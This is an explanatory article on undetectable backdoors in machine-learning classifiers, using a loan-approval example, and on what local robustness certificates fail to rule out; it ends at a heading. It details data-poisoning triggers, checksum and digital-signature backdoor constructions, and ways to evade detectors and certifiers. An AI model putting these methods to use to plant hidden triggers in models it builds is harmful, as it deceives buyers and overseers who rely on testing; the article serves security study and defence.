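# Undetectable backdoors in neural networks and what local robustness certificates leave unchecked

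## What a backdoor is and what it means for one to be undetectable

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a mechanism that lets anyone who knows a secret change the model's output on inputs of their choice. On other inputs, the model behaves as its buyer expects. The trigger is the change to an input that activates the backdoor, and the backdoor key is the secret needed to make that change. Security researchers have built backdoored neural networks since 2017, at first mostly for image recognition. Since 2022, cryptographers have also proved that, if certain mathematical problems are hard to solve, a trainer can give some kinds of model a backdoor that no efficient test will find.

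*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that hires an outside firm, "Snoogle", to train a program to decide on loans. The program is a classifier, which assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels. Here the input is the customer's name, age, income and address and the amount requested, and the labels are "approve" and "refuse". The bank tests the classifier on applications that it withheld from Snoogle, finds it accurate and starts using it. But Snoogle has built in a secret rule that lets it guarantee approval of any application by changing it very slightly, for instance in the last digits of the amount requested. Snoogle can then sell a "profile-cleaning" service to customers whom the bank would have turned down.

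The bank's test fails because held-out data are a sample of ordinary applications. Accuracy on that sample is good evidence about ordinary applications, but it tells the bank almost nothing about very rare inputs, and Snoogle can put its triggers in those. If one ordinary application in a billion happens to carry the trigger, a test on 10,000 applications has about one chance in 100,000 of including a triggered case.

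### Weights and adversarial examples

The classifiers are mostly neural networks, which compute in layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a table of weights, adds some constants and applies a simple non-linear function φ to the result. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, write this as aᵢ = φ(wᵢaᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ), where aᵢ is the output of layer i. The designer chooses the number and size of the layers. A training algorithm sets the weights, usually by starting from random values and adjusting them until the network's outputs match the known labels on a set of examples. A finished network can have millions of weights, and even a buyer who has all of them has no general way to tell from them what the network will do on an untried input.

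Honestly trained networks also have adversarial examples, which are inputs with a slight change, often invisible to people, that alters the model's output when it should not. From the outside, an adversarial example looks much like a triggered input. Gu and colleagues describe adversarial examples as "bugs in non-malicious models", whereas somebody plants a backdoor on purpose. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) add in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* that an attacker usually has to compute an adversarial example for a particular input, while the same trigger works on any input.

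Goldwasser and colleagues distinguish backdoors from naturally occurring adversarial examples in several ways. Anyone can look for adversarial examples, but using the planted trigger requires the key. A trainer can plant a backdoor even if the honest training algorithm produces networks with no adversarial examples at all. Verifying that Snoogle ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data doesn't protect the bank, because Snoogle can tamper with the random numbers the algorithm uses. The backdoor also needs a smaller change to the input. For inputs made of d numbers, they put the change needed at about √d for a naturally occurring adversarial example and about d^ε, for some small ε, for their backdoor. With a million numbers and an ε of 0.1, those are 1,000 and about 4.

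### Backdoors and detectors before 2022

Gu and colleagues studied essentially the same situation as the bank's. A user sends out a network design and training data, receives weights back, and accepts them if the accuracy on held-out data is high enough. The researchers planted the backdoor by data poisoning, which means changing the training data. They copied some of the training images, added a trigger to the copies, gave the copies false labels and trained on the mixture. In one experiment, on handwritten digits, the trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner. They tried all 90 pairings of a true digit with a false one. The error rate on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points compared with the honest network, and the backdoored networks failed to give the false label on at most 0.09% of triggered images. In another experiment, the trigger was a sticker the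 size of a Post-it note on a traffic sign. The backdoored networks classified more than 90% of stop signs with the sticker as speed-limit signs. The researchers then photographed a stop sign near their office with a real yellow Post-it on it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

Testing on held-out data could not reveal these backdoors, but inspecting the networks' internals could. Gu and colleagues found first-layer filters in the digit networks that responded only to the trigger, and three groups of neurons in a traffic-sign network that fired only when the sticker was present.

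Goldblum and colleagues survey many of the detection methods that followed. Tran and colleagues searched the network's internal representations of the training data for directions with abnormal variation. STRIP mixes an incoming input with harmless ones and flags that input if the prediction hardly changes. For each label, Neural Cleanse computes the smallest change that pushes inputs towards it, and treats an unusually small change as evidence of a trigger. MNTD trains a classifier on clean and backdoored networks to tell the two apart. All of these methods depend on a guess about the traces a backdoor leaves, and an attacker who knows the guess can try to remove those traces. For example, Koh and colleagues got poisoned data past anomaly detectors by placing the poisoned inputs close to one another. Wang and colleagues put backdoors into neurons whose weights barely change under pruning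 and further training.

Goldwasser and colleagues call this a series of "cat-and-mouse games". An attack or detector that works against everything published so far may still fail against whatever is published next. Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* quotes a comparison by Vinod Vaikuntanathan, one of the four cryptographers who wrote the 2022 paper. He likened the field to cryptography in the 1950s and 1960s, when people had working systems but no general theory of why they were secure.

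### The definition

To get out of the contest one has to say what "undetectable" means without listing detectors. The 2022 definition begins with an honest training algorithm, Train. It draws labelled examples from a data distribution D (for the bank, applications together with the right decisions) and returns a classifier h, which assigns +1 or −1 to each input x. A backdoor is then a pair of algorithms:

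- Backdoor also draws examples from D, and returns a classifier ĥ together with a key bk.
- Activate takes an input x and the key bk, and returns a new input x′ such that ‖x − x′‖ ≤ γ and ĥ(x′) = −ĥ(x).

The double bars stand for a chosen measure of distance, and γ is the largest change Activate may make to an input. The condition must hold for every x in a stated set, which can be the set of all inputs. In the loan example, Train is the procedure the bank ordered, Backdoor is the one Snoogle ran instead, and Activate is the profile-cleaning service. For models that return a number between −1 and +1 instead of a label, the key holder picks a target of −1 or +1, and the model's output on the changed input must be within a stated distance β of that target.

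Snoogle could satisfy both conditions by adding a conspicuous extra module to the classifier, so undetectability is a further requirement. For every data distribution D, the classifiers that Backdoor produces must be indistinguishable from those that Train produces. A distinguisher is an algorithm that receives a single network made by either Backdoor or Train and has to decide which one made it. If Train gives accurate classifiers, Backdoor must too, because otherwise a distinguisher could tell them apart by measuring accuracy. Undetectability is also relative to a particular honest training procedure, since a network that looks normal beside the products of one training algorithm may look very odd beside those of another.

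The definition guarantees that the key holder can flip the output, but it doesn't rule out outsiders doing the same by other means. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that in one of the 2022 constructions an efficient attacker without the key can find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. Their own definition therefore also requires that no efficient algorithm without the key can match what the key holder does. They also work with a different kind of adversarial example, in which a large change to the input leaves the output almost unchanged.

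### Efficient tests and negligible advantages

Cryptography has a standard, precise definition of "indistinguishable". Let n be a security parameter, a number that sets the scale of the problem (in practice the inputs must be longer than n). An algorithm is efficient if it runs in probabilistic polynomial time, meaning that it may make random choices and the number of steps is at most some fixed power of n. With n = 256, a test that takes n³ steps needs about 17 million, which a computer can do quickly. Trying all 2ⁿ possible keys would take about 10⁷⁷ steps, which is infeasible.

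The advantage of a distinguisher A is the gap between how often it answers "backdoored" on backdoored networks and how often it gives that answer on honest ones:

| Pr[A(ĥ) = 1] − Pr[A(h) = 1] |

The advantage is 0 for a blind guess and 1 for a perfect test. An advantage is negligible if, for every polynomial p, it falls below 1/p(n) once n is large enough. For example, 2⁻ⁿ is negligible, but 1/n² is not. Two families of distributions are computationally indistinguishable if every efficient algorithm has negligible advantage in telling them apart.

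A backdoor is computationally undetectable if no program that finishes in a reasonable time can tell the backdoored network from an honestly trained one. The two networks do differ, and unlimited computation would expose the difference. Encryption is a familiar example of the same property. The message and the key determine the bits sent over an encrypted connection, so the bits are far from random, and an eavesdropper who could try every key would eventually find the one that gives readable text. But if the cipher is good, no program can distinguish the bits from coin tosses in a reasonable time.

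The proofs also depend on assumptions from cryptography. They show that anyone with an efficient test for the backdoor could also solve a problem that cryptographers believe to be hard, such as finding short vectors in high-dimensional lattices, the basis of much encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. Nobody has proved that these problems are hard; the evidence is that many capable people have tried to solve them efficiently and failed.

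Such a definition lets researchers ask whether any efficient detector could exist, while earlier researchers could only ask whether a given detector catches a given attack. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer has to assume the risk of a backdoor. That conclusion is fair for the models their proofs cover, but some backdoors are still detectable, because a careless attacker can leave traces of the kind found in 2017. The guarantees also describe only what happens as n grows, so they don't establish how much computation a test would take on a network of fixed size.

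### What the tester may see

How hard a backdoor is to find depends on how much access the tester has, and the 2022 paper sets out three levels.

A tester with statistic access learns only averages over the data distribution, such as the accuracy or the average loss. A backdoor is undetectable at this level if, for every statistic q the tester may request, the average of q differs by at most some small ε between the honest and the backdoored model. The bank's held-out test and the acceptance test in the 2017 experiments are both tests of this kind.

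A tester with black-box access can submit any input, see the output, and choose later inputs based on earlier outputs. This allows much more than a held-out test does, because the tester can deliberately try strange inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to use digital signatures to plant a black-box undetectable backdoor in any classifier. The added mechanism may be obvious to anyone who inspects the model's internals. Michael Kim, a coauthor, told Quanta Magazine that it could be a separate piece of Python code.

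With white-box access, the tester receives the complete description of the network, including every weight, and may run any efficient analysis on it. Someone who has the weights can also run the network, so a white-box undetectable backdoor is also black-box undetectable. Here "black-box" and "white-box" describe what the tester knows, although in much of the security literature they describe what the attacker knows. The white-box proofs of 2022 covered only certain networks with a single hidden layer. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) notes that they left the question open for models in general.

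### Computational and statistical undetectability

All three levels can limit the tester's computing power. Statistical undetectability drops that limit and instead requires the two distributions over networks to be nearly the same. The usual measure of their difference is the total variation distance, which for densities ρ₀ and ρ₁ is ½∫|ρ₁(x) − ρ₀(x)|dx. No test of a single sample can have an advantage greater than this distance, however long it runs. For example, if a loaded die lands on six a quarter of the time and the other five faces are equally likely, its distance from a fair die is 1/12. Someone who sees one roll and must say which die produced it will be right at most about 54% of the time.

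Bogdanov and colleagues prove white-box undetectability in this sense for a class of deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses n input numbers into m. The distance between honest and backdoored networks is at most about √(m/n), up to logarithmic factors. In one respect this guarantee is weaker than the computational one, because the distance shrinks as n grows relative to m but is not negligible in the cryptographers' sense. The same paper gives a simple test that comes close to this limit. It adds up the squares of all the entries in the first layer, and the total tends to be slightly too small in a backdoored network. If a layer compresses 10,000 numbers into 100, √(m/n) is 0.1, so a tester can learn little from one network. But a trainer who supplied several hundred, each with its own freshly planted backdoor, would run a real risk of detection, because averaging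 over them would reveal the shortfall.

### Asking for a guarantee instead

A bank that cannot find a backdoor might instead ask for a guarantee about how the classifier behaves, such as a local robustness certificate. This is a proof that a model's prediction is the same for all inputs within a stated distance of one given input.

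## What a local robustness certificate proves and where a trigger escapes it

Let f be the classifier that Snoogle delivered and x one loan application. A local robustness certificate for x with radius r is a proof of this statement:

for every possible input x′, if ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r, then f(x′) = f(x).

The inputs within distance r of x form a ball around it, and the certified radius is the largest r for which the bank has such a proof. Testing can't replace the proof, because even a small ball around an image contains far more images than anyone could try. The proof also holds regardless of how the network was made. If Snoogle's trigger changes an application by at most γ, and the bank has a valid certificate for x with a radius of at least γ, the trigger can't reverse the decision on x, however well Snoogle has hidden the backdoor.

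The distance between x and x′ can be measured in several ways, each based on the change δ = x′ − x. The ℓ2 length of δ is the ordinary straight-line distance, √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …). Its ℓ∞ length is the largest change to any single number in the input, and its ℓ0 length is how many numbers change. A certificate always refers to one of these measures or to another set of changes that its user specified beforehand.

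Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, distinguish verifying from certifying. A verifier receives a network f, an input x and a radius r, and either proves that f's prediction stays the same within r of x or answers "unknown". It is complete if it also produces a counterexample whenever the statement is false. A certification procedure receives only f and x and returns a radius for which the statement holds. Given a complete verifier, one could find the radius by binary search, but each step could take a very long time.

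### Verifying the network itself

One way to get a certificate is to work out which outputs the given network can produce over the whole ball. For example, suppose a network has a single input x and two hidden neurons, h₁ = ReLU(x + 1) and h₂ = ReLU(x), where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The output is s = h₁ − h₂, and the network approves if s is above 0.4. The bank wants a certificate for x = 0.5 with radius 0.5, which must cover every x from 0 to 1.

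The simplest verifier propagates intervals through the layers. Here h₁ lies between 1 and 2 and h₂ between 0 and 1, so s lies between 0 and 2. The lower end is below 0.4, so the attempt fails, even though s is 1 for every x in the range. The interval for s is too wide because its lower end combines the smallest h₁ with the largest h₂, and no single x produces both.

The two standard repairs are to split the range or to propagate linear expressions instead of plain numbers. If the verifier splits the range, the same interval arithmetic gives s ≥ 0.5 on both [0, 0.5] and [0.5, 1], which is enough. If it propagates linear expressions, it records that h₁ = x + 1 and h₂ = x on the full range, and the x cancels. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021) describe the general version of the second repair in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*. For each layer, the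 verifier computes one linear function that lies below the layer's output and one that lies above it. The certificate holds if the resulting lower bound on the predicted label's score exceeds the upper bound on every other score.

In a larger network the linear bounds are no longer exact. When a neuron's input can be either positive or negative within the ball, two straight lines can only enclose the kink in its ReLU with some slack, which builds up from layer to layer. A verifier can remove the slack by treating "neuron on" and "neuron off" as separate cases, but k such neurons can lead to 2ᵏ cases, or about 10³⁰ when k = 100.

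Better bookkeeping is unlikely to make exact verification fast in general, because a ReLU network can encode a logic puzzle. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) includes a benchmark that does this. The puzzle is a list of conditions such as "a or b or not c", where each letter is true (1) or false (0), and the question is whether some assignment meets all of them. That condition fails only when a = 0, b = 0 and c = 1, and a neuron computing ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 in exactly that case. Other neurons can penalise inputs that are neither 0 nor 1. The network can then produce a certain output if and only if the puzzle has a solution, so a fast exact verifier would also solve all such puzzles quickly. Brau and colleagues cite the proof by Katz and colleagues that complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete,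 and every known method for NP-complete problems takes exponential time in the worst case.

Many real networks are much easier to verify than the worst case, but an untrusted supplier can partly control how hard its network is to verify. Kaulen and colleagues also describe Relusplitter, a tool that makes a network harder to verify without changing the function it computes. It increases the number of neurons that the verifier can't determine to be on or off. Its makers use it to produce harder test problems, but Snoogle could use the same method to make its classifier slow to check.

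In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report how far verification tools have progressed. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with case splitting on a graphics processor. It settled 3,164 problems, 1,982 with a proof and 1,182 with a counterexample. The image classifiers for the CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet datasets had 2.5 to 3.8 million weights, and the small vision transformers had about 70,000. The largest network had 138 million weights, but the organisers set only 18 problems on it, some of which allowed a change to just one pixel.

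A proof can also be wrong because the program that produced it has a bug. The 2026 competition organisers counted 94 verdicts from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, that were wrong or lacked a required counterexample. They counted 58 for a tool called nnenum and one for the winner. Every problem in SoundnessBench, one of the competition's benchmarks, has a counterexample that ordinary search is unlikely to find, so a tool that claims a proof there probably has a bug.

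Rounding is another difficulty, because many verifiers reason about exact real numbers while computers round at every step. According to *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), a verifier that ignores rounding offers no safety guarantee against malicious inputs or malicious weights. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) describes neurons that respond to the machine's precision or the order in which it adds numbers, and can trigger arbitrary behaviour. Such a backdoor needs no change to the input, so a proof could be correct for a network that uses exact arithmetic and still not hold for the deployed one.

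### Adding noise and taking a vote

The other main way is to replace the network by something easier to reason about. In randomized smoothing, the user makes many copies of the input x, adds random noise to each, runs the original classifier f on all of them and returns the most common label. The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ for every number in the input. The resulting classifier is

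g(x) = the label c for which Pr[f(x + noise) = c] is largest.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved exactly how large an ℓ2 radius this gives. Suppose there are two labels and f approves a noisy copy of x with probability p, where p is above ½. If an attacker moves x by δ, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves with it, and some copies may cross into the region where f refuses. The bank doesn't know the shape of that region, so it has to assume the worst. Cohen and colleagues showed that the worst shape is a flat boundary at right angles to δ. With that boundary, the probability of approval after the move is

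Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal random number falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse function. This stays above ½ as long as ‖δ‖ is smaller than

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p).

With more than two labels, the radius is (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), where p_A is the probability of the most common label and p_B is that of the runner-up. If the user knows only p_A, the cautious choice is p_B = 1 − p_A, which gives the shorter formula again.

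For example, if σ is 0.5 and p is 0.99, then Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and the certified radius is about 1.16. If p were 0.9, the radius would be about 0.64. Cohen and colleagues also proved that these probabilities alone cannot certify a larger radius, because for any change longer than R, some classifier has the same probabilities at x but gives a different majority label after the change.

The user can't compute p exactly and has to estimate it from samples, so the certificate has a small risk of being wrong, which the user chooses. Sampling also limits the radius. Suppose the classifier gives all 100,000 noisy copies the same label and the user accepts a 0.1% risk. The user can then conclude only that p is at least about 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.8σ, or 1.9 at σ = 0.5. With the same number of samples and the same risk, the user can't certify a larger radius even if the true p is higher.

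The theorem assumes nothing about f, so it applies to a network of any size or design, including one with a backdoor. This is why smoothing is also suggested as a way to neutralise backdoors. But the certificate covers only the smoothed classifier g, so if the bank certifies g and then runs f to save money, it has no guarantee.

### How much current methods certify

The usual measure is certified accuracy at radius r, the share of test inputs that a model labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports some of the best recent figures for deterministic certificates. Its networks have a known Lipschitz constant L, meaning that a change of ℓ2 length d in the input moves the output scores by at most L·d. If the top score exceeds the runner-up by a margin m, no input change shorter than m/(√2·L) can alter the label. With L = 1 and top scores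 of 0.9 and 0.2, the certified radius is about 0.49.

A single run of the network gives this certificate. A buyer can also derive a bound on L from the weights by multiplying the bounds for each layer, and so doesn't need to trust the trainer's figure. For ordinary networks the product is so large that the radius is close to zero. Hu and colleagues therefore build every layer with a constant of at most 1 and train the network to produce wide margins. Their networks have up to 2 billion weights, while most earlier systems of this type had at most 32 million.

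The table compares some of their results with the 2019 results for smoothing. ImageNet contains photographs in 1,000 categories, and CIFAR-10 contains very small pictures in ten categories. All radii are ℓ2 lengths, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Source | Method | Images | Radius | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | smoothing | ImageNet | 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
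| Cohen and colleagues | smoothing | ImageNet | 1.0 | 57% | 37% |
| Cohen and colleagues | smoothing | ImageNet | 3.0 | 44% | 12% |
| Hu and colleagues | Lipschitz, 2 billion weights | ImageNet | 0.14 | 57% | 41% |
| Hu and colleagues | Lipschitz, 2 billion weights | ImageNet | 1.0 | 41% | 22% |
| Hu and colleagues | Lipschitz, 512 million weights | CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | 93% | 82% |
| Hu and colleagues | Lipschitz, 512 million weights | CIFAR-10 | 0.42 | 93% | 56% |

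At radius 1.0 on ImageNet, smoothing had a higher certified accuracy in 2019 than the large Lipschitz network has now, but the Lipschitz certificate is deterministic and takes much less computation. These radii are small. Cohen and colleagues note that a perturbation of length 1.0 can change one pixel by the full 255 brightness levels, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each.

The Lipschitz approach is hard to apply to transformers, the design behind current language models. Their central operation, attention, has no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional image networks.

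### Certificates for text

A certificate for text has to begin with a list of permitted edits, because words aren't numbers and a sentence has no obvious ball around it. One option is to give each word a set of substitutes. A 20-word sentence with five substitutes per word has 6²⁰ versions, or almost four quadrillion, but a verifier can cover them all at once. It represents each word as a list of numbers, draws a box around the word and its substitutes, and propagates the boxes through the network. Jia and colleagues certified text classifiers this way in 2019. In the text version of smoothing, the user deletes random words instead of adding Gaussian noise and again takes a majority vote. That certificate holds as long as the attacker changes no more than a certain number of words.

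Kaulen and colleagues describe safeNLP, a benchmark in which each box represents a whole sentence. Its makers collected medical queries and questions from people asking whether they were talking to a robot. They produced variants of each sentence with the same meaning by changing characters, changing words, and having a language model paraphrase it. An embedding model turned every variant into a list of 30 numbers. The task is to prove that a small classifier gives the right label everywhere in the smallest box containing all the variants of a sentence.

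The proof covers only the classifier, which has about 4,000 weights, and not the much larger embedding model in front of it. It also may not cover edits that the benchmark's makers didn't generate. If a backdoor responds to an odd phrase added at the end of a sentence, a certificate about synonyms doesn't rule it out, and the phrase may well move the sentence out of the certified box.

### Triggers outside the ball

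A trigger on an image can also lie outside the certified radius. Suppose the trigger is a patch that turns nine pixels of a greyscale picture from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Its ℓ2 length is √9 = 3. The smoothed classifier with σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99 has a certified radius of 1.16, so the trigger lies well outside it even though the certificate is valid. If all 100,000 noisy copies agreed, the radius would still be only 1.9. On a colour picture, where each pixel has three numbers, the patch would have length √27, or about 5.2.

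Some triggers fall within the certified radius. The single bright pixel that Gu and colleagues used on handwritten digits changes an image by a distance of at most 1, so a certified radius of 1.16 for a clean digit guarantees that adding the pixel won't change the prediction for that digit. A sticker on a traffic sign changes many more pixels, so it can fall outside the radius.

The bank could try to certify a larger radius by adding more noise. To reach 3 with p = 0.99, σ would have to be about 1.3, which is more than the difference between black and white. Noise of that size destroys much of the information in a picture. In the 2019 results, smoothing certified only 12% of ImageNet pictures at radius 3.0.

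Changing the measure of distance changes which triggers a certificate leaves out. In one of the 2025 competition's benchmarks, the verifier has to prove that a small vision transformer keeps its label when each of the 3,072 numbers in a picture changes by up to 1/255. This ℓ∞ certificate covers faint changes spread over the whole picture, but not a change of 2/255 to a single number, let alone a white patch. An ℓ2 certificate with radius 1 allows larger local changes, but if all nine pixels in a patch change equally, each can change by at most one third of the full range.

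Verifiers can also handle other kinds of change. The competition includes problems about small camera movements and about distortions that a second network generates. But the user always has to specify in advance which changes to check. If Snoogle knows which certificate the bank will ask for, it can choose a trigger that the certificate doesn't cover.

### Inputs that nobody certified

Each certificate covers one input. Lorenz and colleagues distinguish offline certification, where the user certifies a held-out sample before deployment, from online certification, where the user certifies every input as it arrives. They argue that offline figures become irrelevant once an attacker makes the deployed inputs differ from the sample.

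This objection is too strong for small triggers. Suppose 95% of the bank's held-out applications have a certificate with radius r. About 95% of new ordinary applications would then have one too, even if nobody computes it. A trigger no longer than r fails on all of these applications. The remaining 5% have no such protection, and Snoogle can run the same verifier to find them and look for customers among those applicants. For triggers longer than r, the certificates don't help, and the objection of Lorenz and colleagues stands.

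Online certification gives the bank more protection. The bank certifies the triggered application x′ without seeing the original x. If f gives x and x′ different labels, the certified balls around them can't overlap, because an input in both would need two labels. The two radii therefore add up to at most the distance between x and x′, so a very small trigger leaves x′ with a very small radius. If the bank requires a minimum radius and sends everything else to a human clerk, the clerk will review any application whose label Snoogle changed with a trigger smaller than that minimum.

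An attacker can then target the certifier itself. Lorenz and colleagues built backdoors whose trigger stops the certifier from proving robustness, so the system has to fall back on a slower or less accurate alternative. They planted them either by training the network themselves or by adding poisoned examples to someone else's training data. With 1% of the data poisoned, the share of certifiable predictions fell by up to 95 percentage points. Existing backdoor defences, which they adapted to this attack, had little or no effect. Such attacks can't produce a false certificate, but they can make a system that relies on online certification too slow or inaccurate to use.

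### Wrong labels with valid certificates

A certificate also doesn't show that a label is correct. Brau and colleagues point out that if a model is confidently wrong at x, a certificate guarantees only that the model stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood. Certifying correctness would require the true label, and anyone who had that label wouldn't need the model.

So a triggered input can have its own certificate if the trigger moves the input far enough. The clean picture and the picture with the nine-pixel patch are 3 apart. Both can have a certified radius of 1.16, one with the correct label and one with Snoogle's, and the two balls are still about 0.7 apart. A trainer can produce this result by also training the network to give the false label to noisy copies of triggered pictures. The smoothing theorem doesn't prevent this, because it takes the network's votes as given.

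Attackers can get certified wrong labels even from networks without a backdoor. In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) looked for changes to pictures that are large in ℓ2 norm but smooth and nearly colourless, so that people hardly notice them. They searched for changes that would put a picture deep inside the region of a wrong label. In one case, a smoothed ImageNet classifier labelled a black swan as a hook and issued a large certified radius. On CIFAR-10, one version of the attack succeeded on every picture for which the classifier gave an answer. They also attacked a classifier whose certificates came from bound propagation.

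They write that the manipulated pictures had larger radii on average than natural ones. Their figures support this for CIFAR-10, where at σ = 0.5 the mean was 0.65 for manipulated pictures and 0.47 for natural ones. On ImageNet, the means were almost equal at σ = 0.25, and at σ = 0.5 the manipulated pictures had the smaller mean, 0.38 compared with 0.61. The ImageNet attack tried only ten target labels to save computation, so a more thorough search might have done better. Either way, the bank can't use a large radius as a sign that an input is clean.

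A certificate can help an attacker by identifying a ball around the input that contains no adversarial examples, so the attacker can start searching outside it. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) reports an attack that uses this information. The attack found the smallest adversarial example 74% more often than comparable attacks, and its median change to the input was more than 10% smaller.

The certificates are still true, since each wrongly labelled picture lies in a ball where the network's label is constant. But this stability is not evidence that nobody has tampered with the input.

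### Too little sensitivity

A classifier that approves every loan has a local certificate with an infinite radius at every application. Certified accuracy excludes such a model because it also requires correct labels, but the certificate alone doesn't. The certificate only limits oversensitivity, where the output changes although it should stay the same. A model can also fail by keeping its output the same when the input has changed in a way that matters.

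Jacobsen and colleagues (2019), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, showed that this happens in practice. For almost any handwritten digit or ImageNet picture, they could change the content that determines its class without changing the network's internal activations. Such inputs are called invariance-based adversarial examples. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr and colleagues made them for certified models. Their changes were small enough that the models' predictions provably stayed the same, but people assigned the changed pictures to a different class.

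A certified radius can be too large. Suppose a bank's rules allow loans up to a certain amount, and an application is just below the limit. If the certified ball around it reaches past the limit, the certificate proves that the classifier gives the same answer on both sides, so the classifier must be wrong on one of them. The radius shouldn't exceed the distance to the nearest input that should get a different label, and that distance varies from input to input.

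This gap matters because the backdoor that Bogdanov and colleagues plant relies on this kind of insensitivity. In the loan example, Snoogle could take an application that the bank would approve, rewrite most of it, and still get approval. A local certificate for the original application can't expose this, because it proves only that the output stays constant within its radius.

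## Hiding a trigger behind a digital signature

Snoogle needs a trigger that it can add to any application but that nobody else will find, however many inputs they try. Goldwasser and colleagues get one from digital signatures, which software companies use to show that an update comes from them. Snoogle doesn't need the training data or have to change the original network's weights, because the backdoor is a separate circuit that runs alongside the network and occasionally overrides its output. Goldwasser and colleagues introduce the idea with a simpler version without cryptography.

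### A checksum as the trigger

Snoogle picks a number n, say 2,048, that is much smaller than the number of values in an input. It divides the input values into n groups and chooses a secret bit, 0 or 1, for each group. The circuit assigns 0 to every negative value and 1 to every other value, then computes each group's parity, which is 1 if the group has an odd number of 1s and 0 otherwise. The checksum holds if every group's parity equals its secret bit.

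If the checksum fails, the circuit outputs the original network's answer. If it holds, the circuit instead outputs the sign of one particular input value, which Snoogle can set to produce "approve" or "refuse".

Suppose n = 3 and an application has twelve values, in three groups with signs 1011, 0110 and 1000. The parities are 1, 0 and 1, and the secret bits are 1, 1 and 0. The first group already matches, so Snoogle flips one sign in each of the other two. In general it needs at most n flips, plus one more if the value that determines the output has the wrong sign. The flips don't change the size of any value, and Snoogle can keep the change small by flipping the value closest to zero in each group that doesn't match.

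If someone chooses an input without knowing the secret bits, it matches each bit with probability ½, so it passes the whole checksum with probability 2⁻ⁿ. For n = 2,048, this is less than one in 10⁶¹⁶. A tester who can only query the model will therefore practically never trigger even this simple backdoor.

But anyone who reads the circuit learns the secret bits and can then trigger the backdoor on any application. A customer who knows the grouping can learn the secret bits without reading the circuit, because they are the parities of a single triggered application.

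### Replacing the checksum with a signature

A digital signature scheme has three algorithms. One generates a secret signing key sk and a public verification key vk. Sign(sk, m) returns a signature σ for a message m. Verify(vk, m, σ) accepts or rejects the signature, and anyone can run it.

The construction needs a strongly unforgeable signature scheme. In such a scheme, an efficient attacker who has vk and can obtain signatures on any messages it chooses still has only a negligible chance of producing a valid message-signature pair that it hasn't already received. A new signature on an old message also counts as a forgery. Such schemes exist if one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. Most of modern cryptography already depends on that assumption.

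Snoogle generates the two keys, writes vk into the circuit and keeps sk as the backdoor key. Suppose that inputs are strings of bits and signatures are n bits long. The circuit reads each input as x = (w, y, σ), where σ has n bits, y is a single bit, and w is everything else. With h as the original model, the backdoored model is

h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if Verify(vk, (w, y), σ) accepts, and h(w, y, σ) otherwise.

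If +1 means "approve", Snoogle sets y to 0, computes σ = Sign(sk, (w, y)) and writes both into the application. This changes at most n + 1 bits and leaves w as it was, which can include the name, the income and all but the last digits of the amount. Because the signature covers w, every application needs a different trigger, whereas the stickers and bright pixels used as triggers in 2017 worked on any picture.

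### Why testing can't reveal it

The models h and h̃ give the same answer to every query that doesn't contain a valid signature. A black-box tester's advantage in telling them apart is therefore at most the probability that one of its queries contains a valid signature.

To show that this probability is negligible, we turn a successful tester into a forger. The forger receives a verification key vk but not the signing key. It trains a classifier h honestly, adds the circuit with vk to get h̃, and lets the tester query h̃. It runs Verify on each query and outputs any valid signature as a forgery. Training and testing are both efficient, so the forger is too. If the signature scheme is unforgeable, the forger can therefore succeed with only negligible probability.

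The forger knows the complete description of h̃, including vk, and could give all of it to the tester without affecting the argument. So even a buyer who has every weight can't efficiently find an input on which h and h̃ differ, unless the buyer can forge signatures, although such inputs exist within n + 1 bits of every application.

A buyer who has the network's weights can easily see the verification circuit, so the backdoor is not white-box undetectable. The weights do not help the buyer find an input that activates the backdoor, which is a separate problem from detecting it.

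Seeing the circuit may be reason enough for the bank to reject the network, but Snoogle could say that it is a watermark, which lets a model's owner prove that a copy is theirs. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra, 2025) uses much the same mechanism for this purpose. Its watermarked networks gave the owner's chosen label to all 100 test images when the images came with valid signatures. Without valid signatures, a network trained on CIFAR-10 gave that label to 14% of the images, and one trained on ImageNet gave it to none. Like the backdoor, this kind of watermark overrules the network when it receives a valid signature, so the presence of a verifier doesn't show what it is for.

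### Why triggered inputs don't help outsiders

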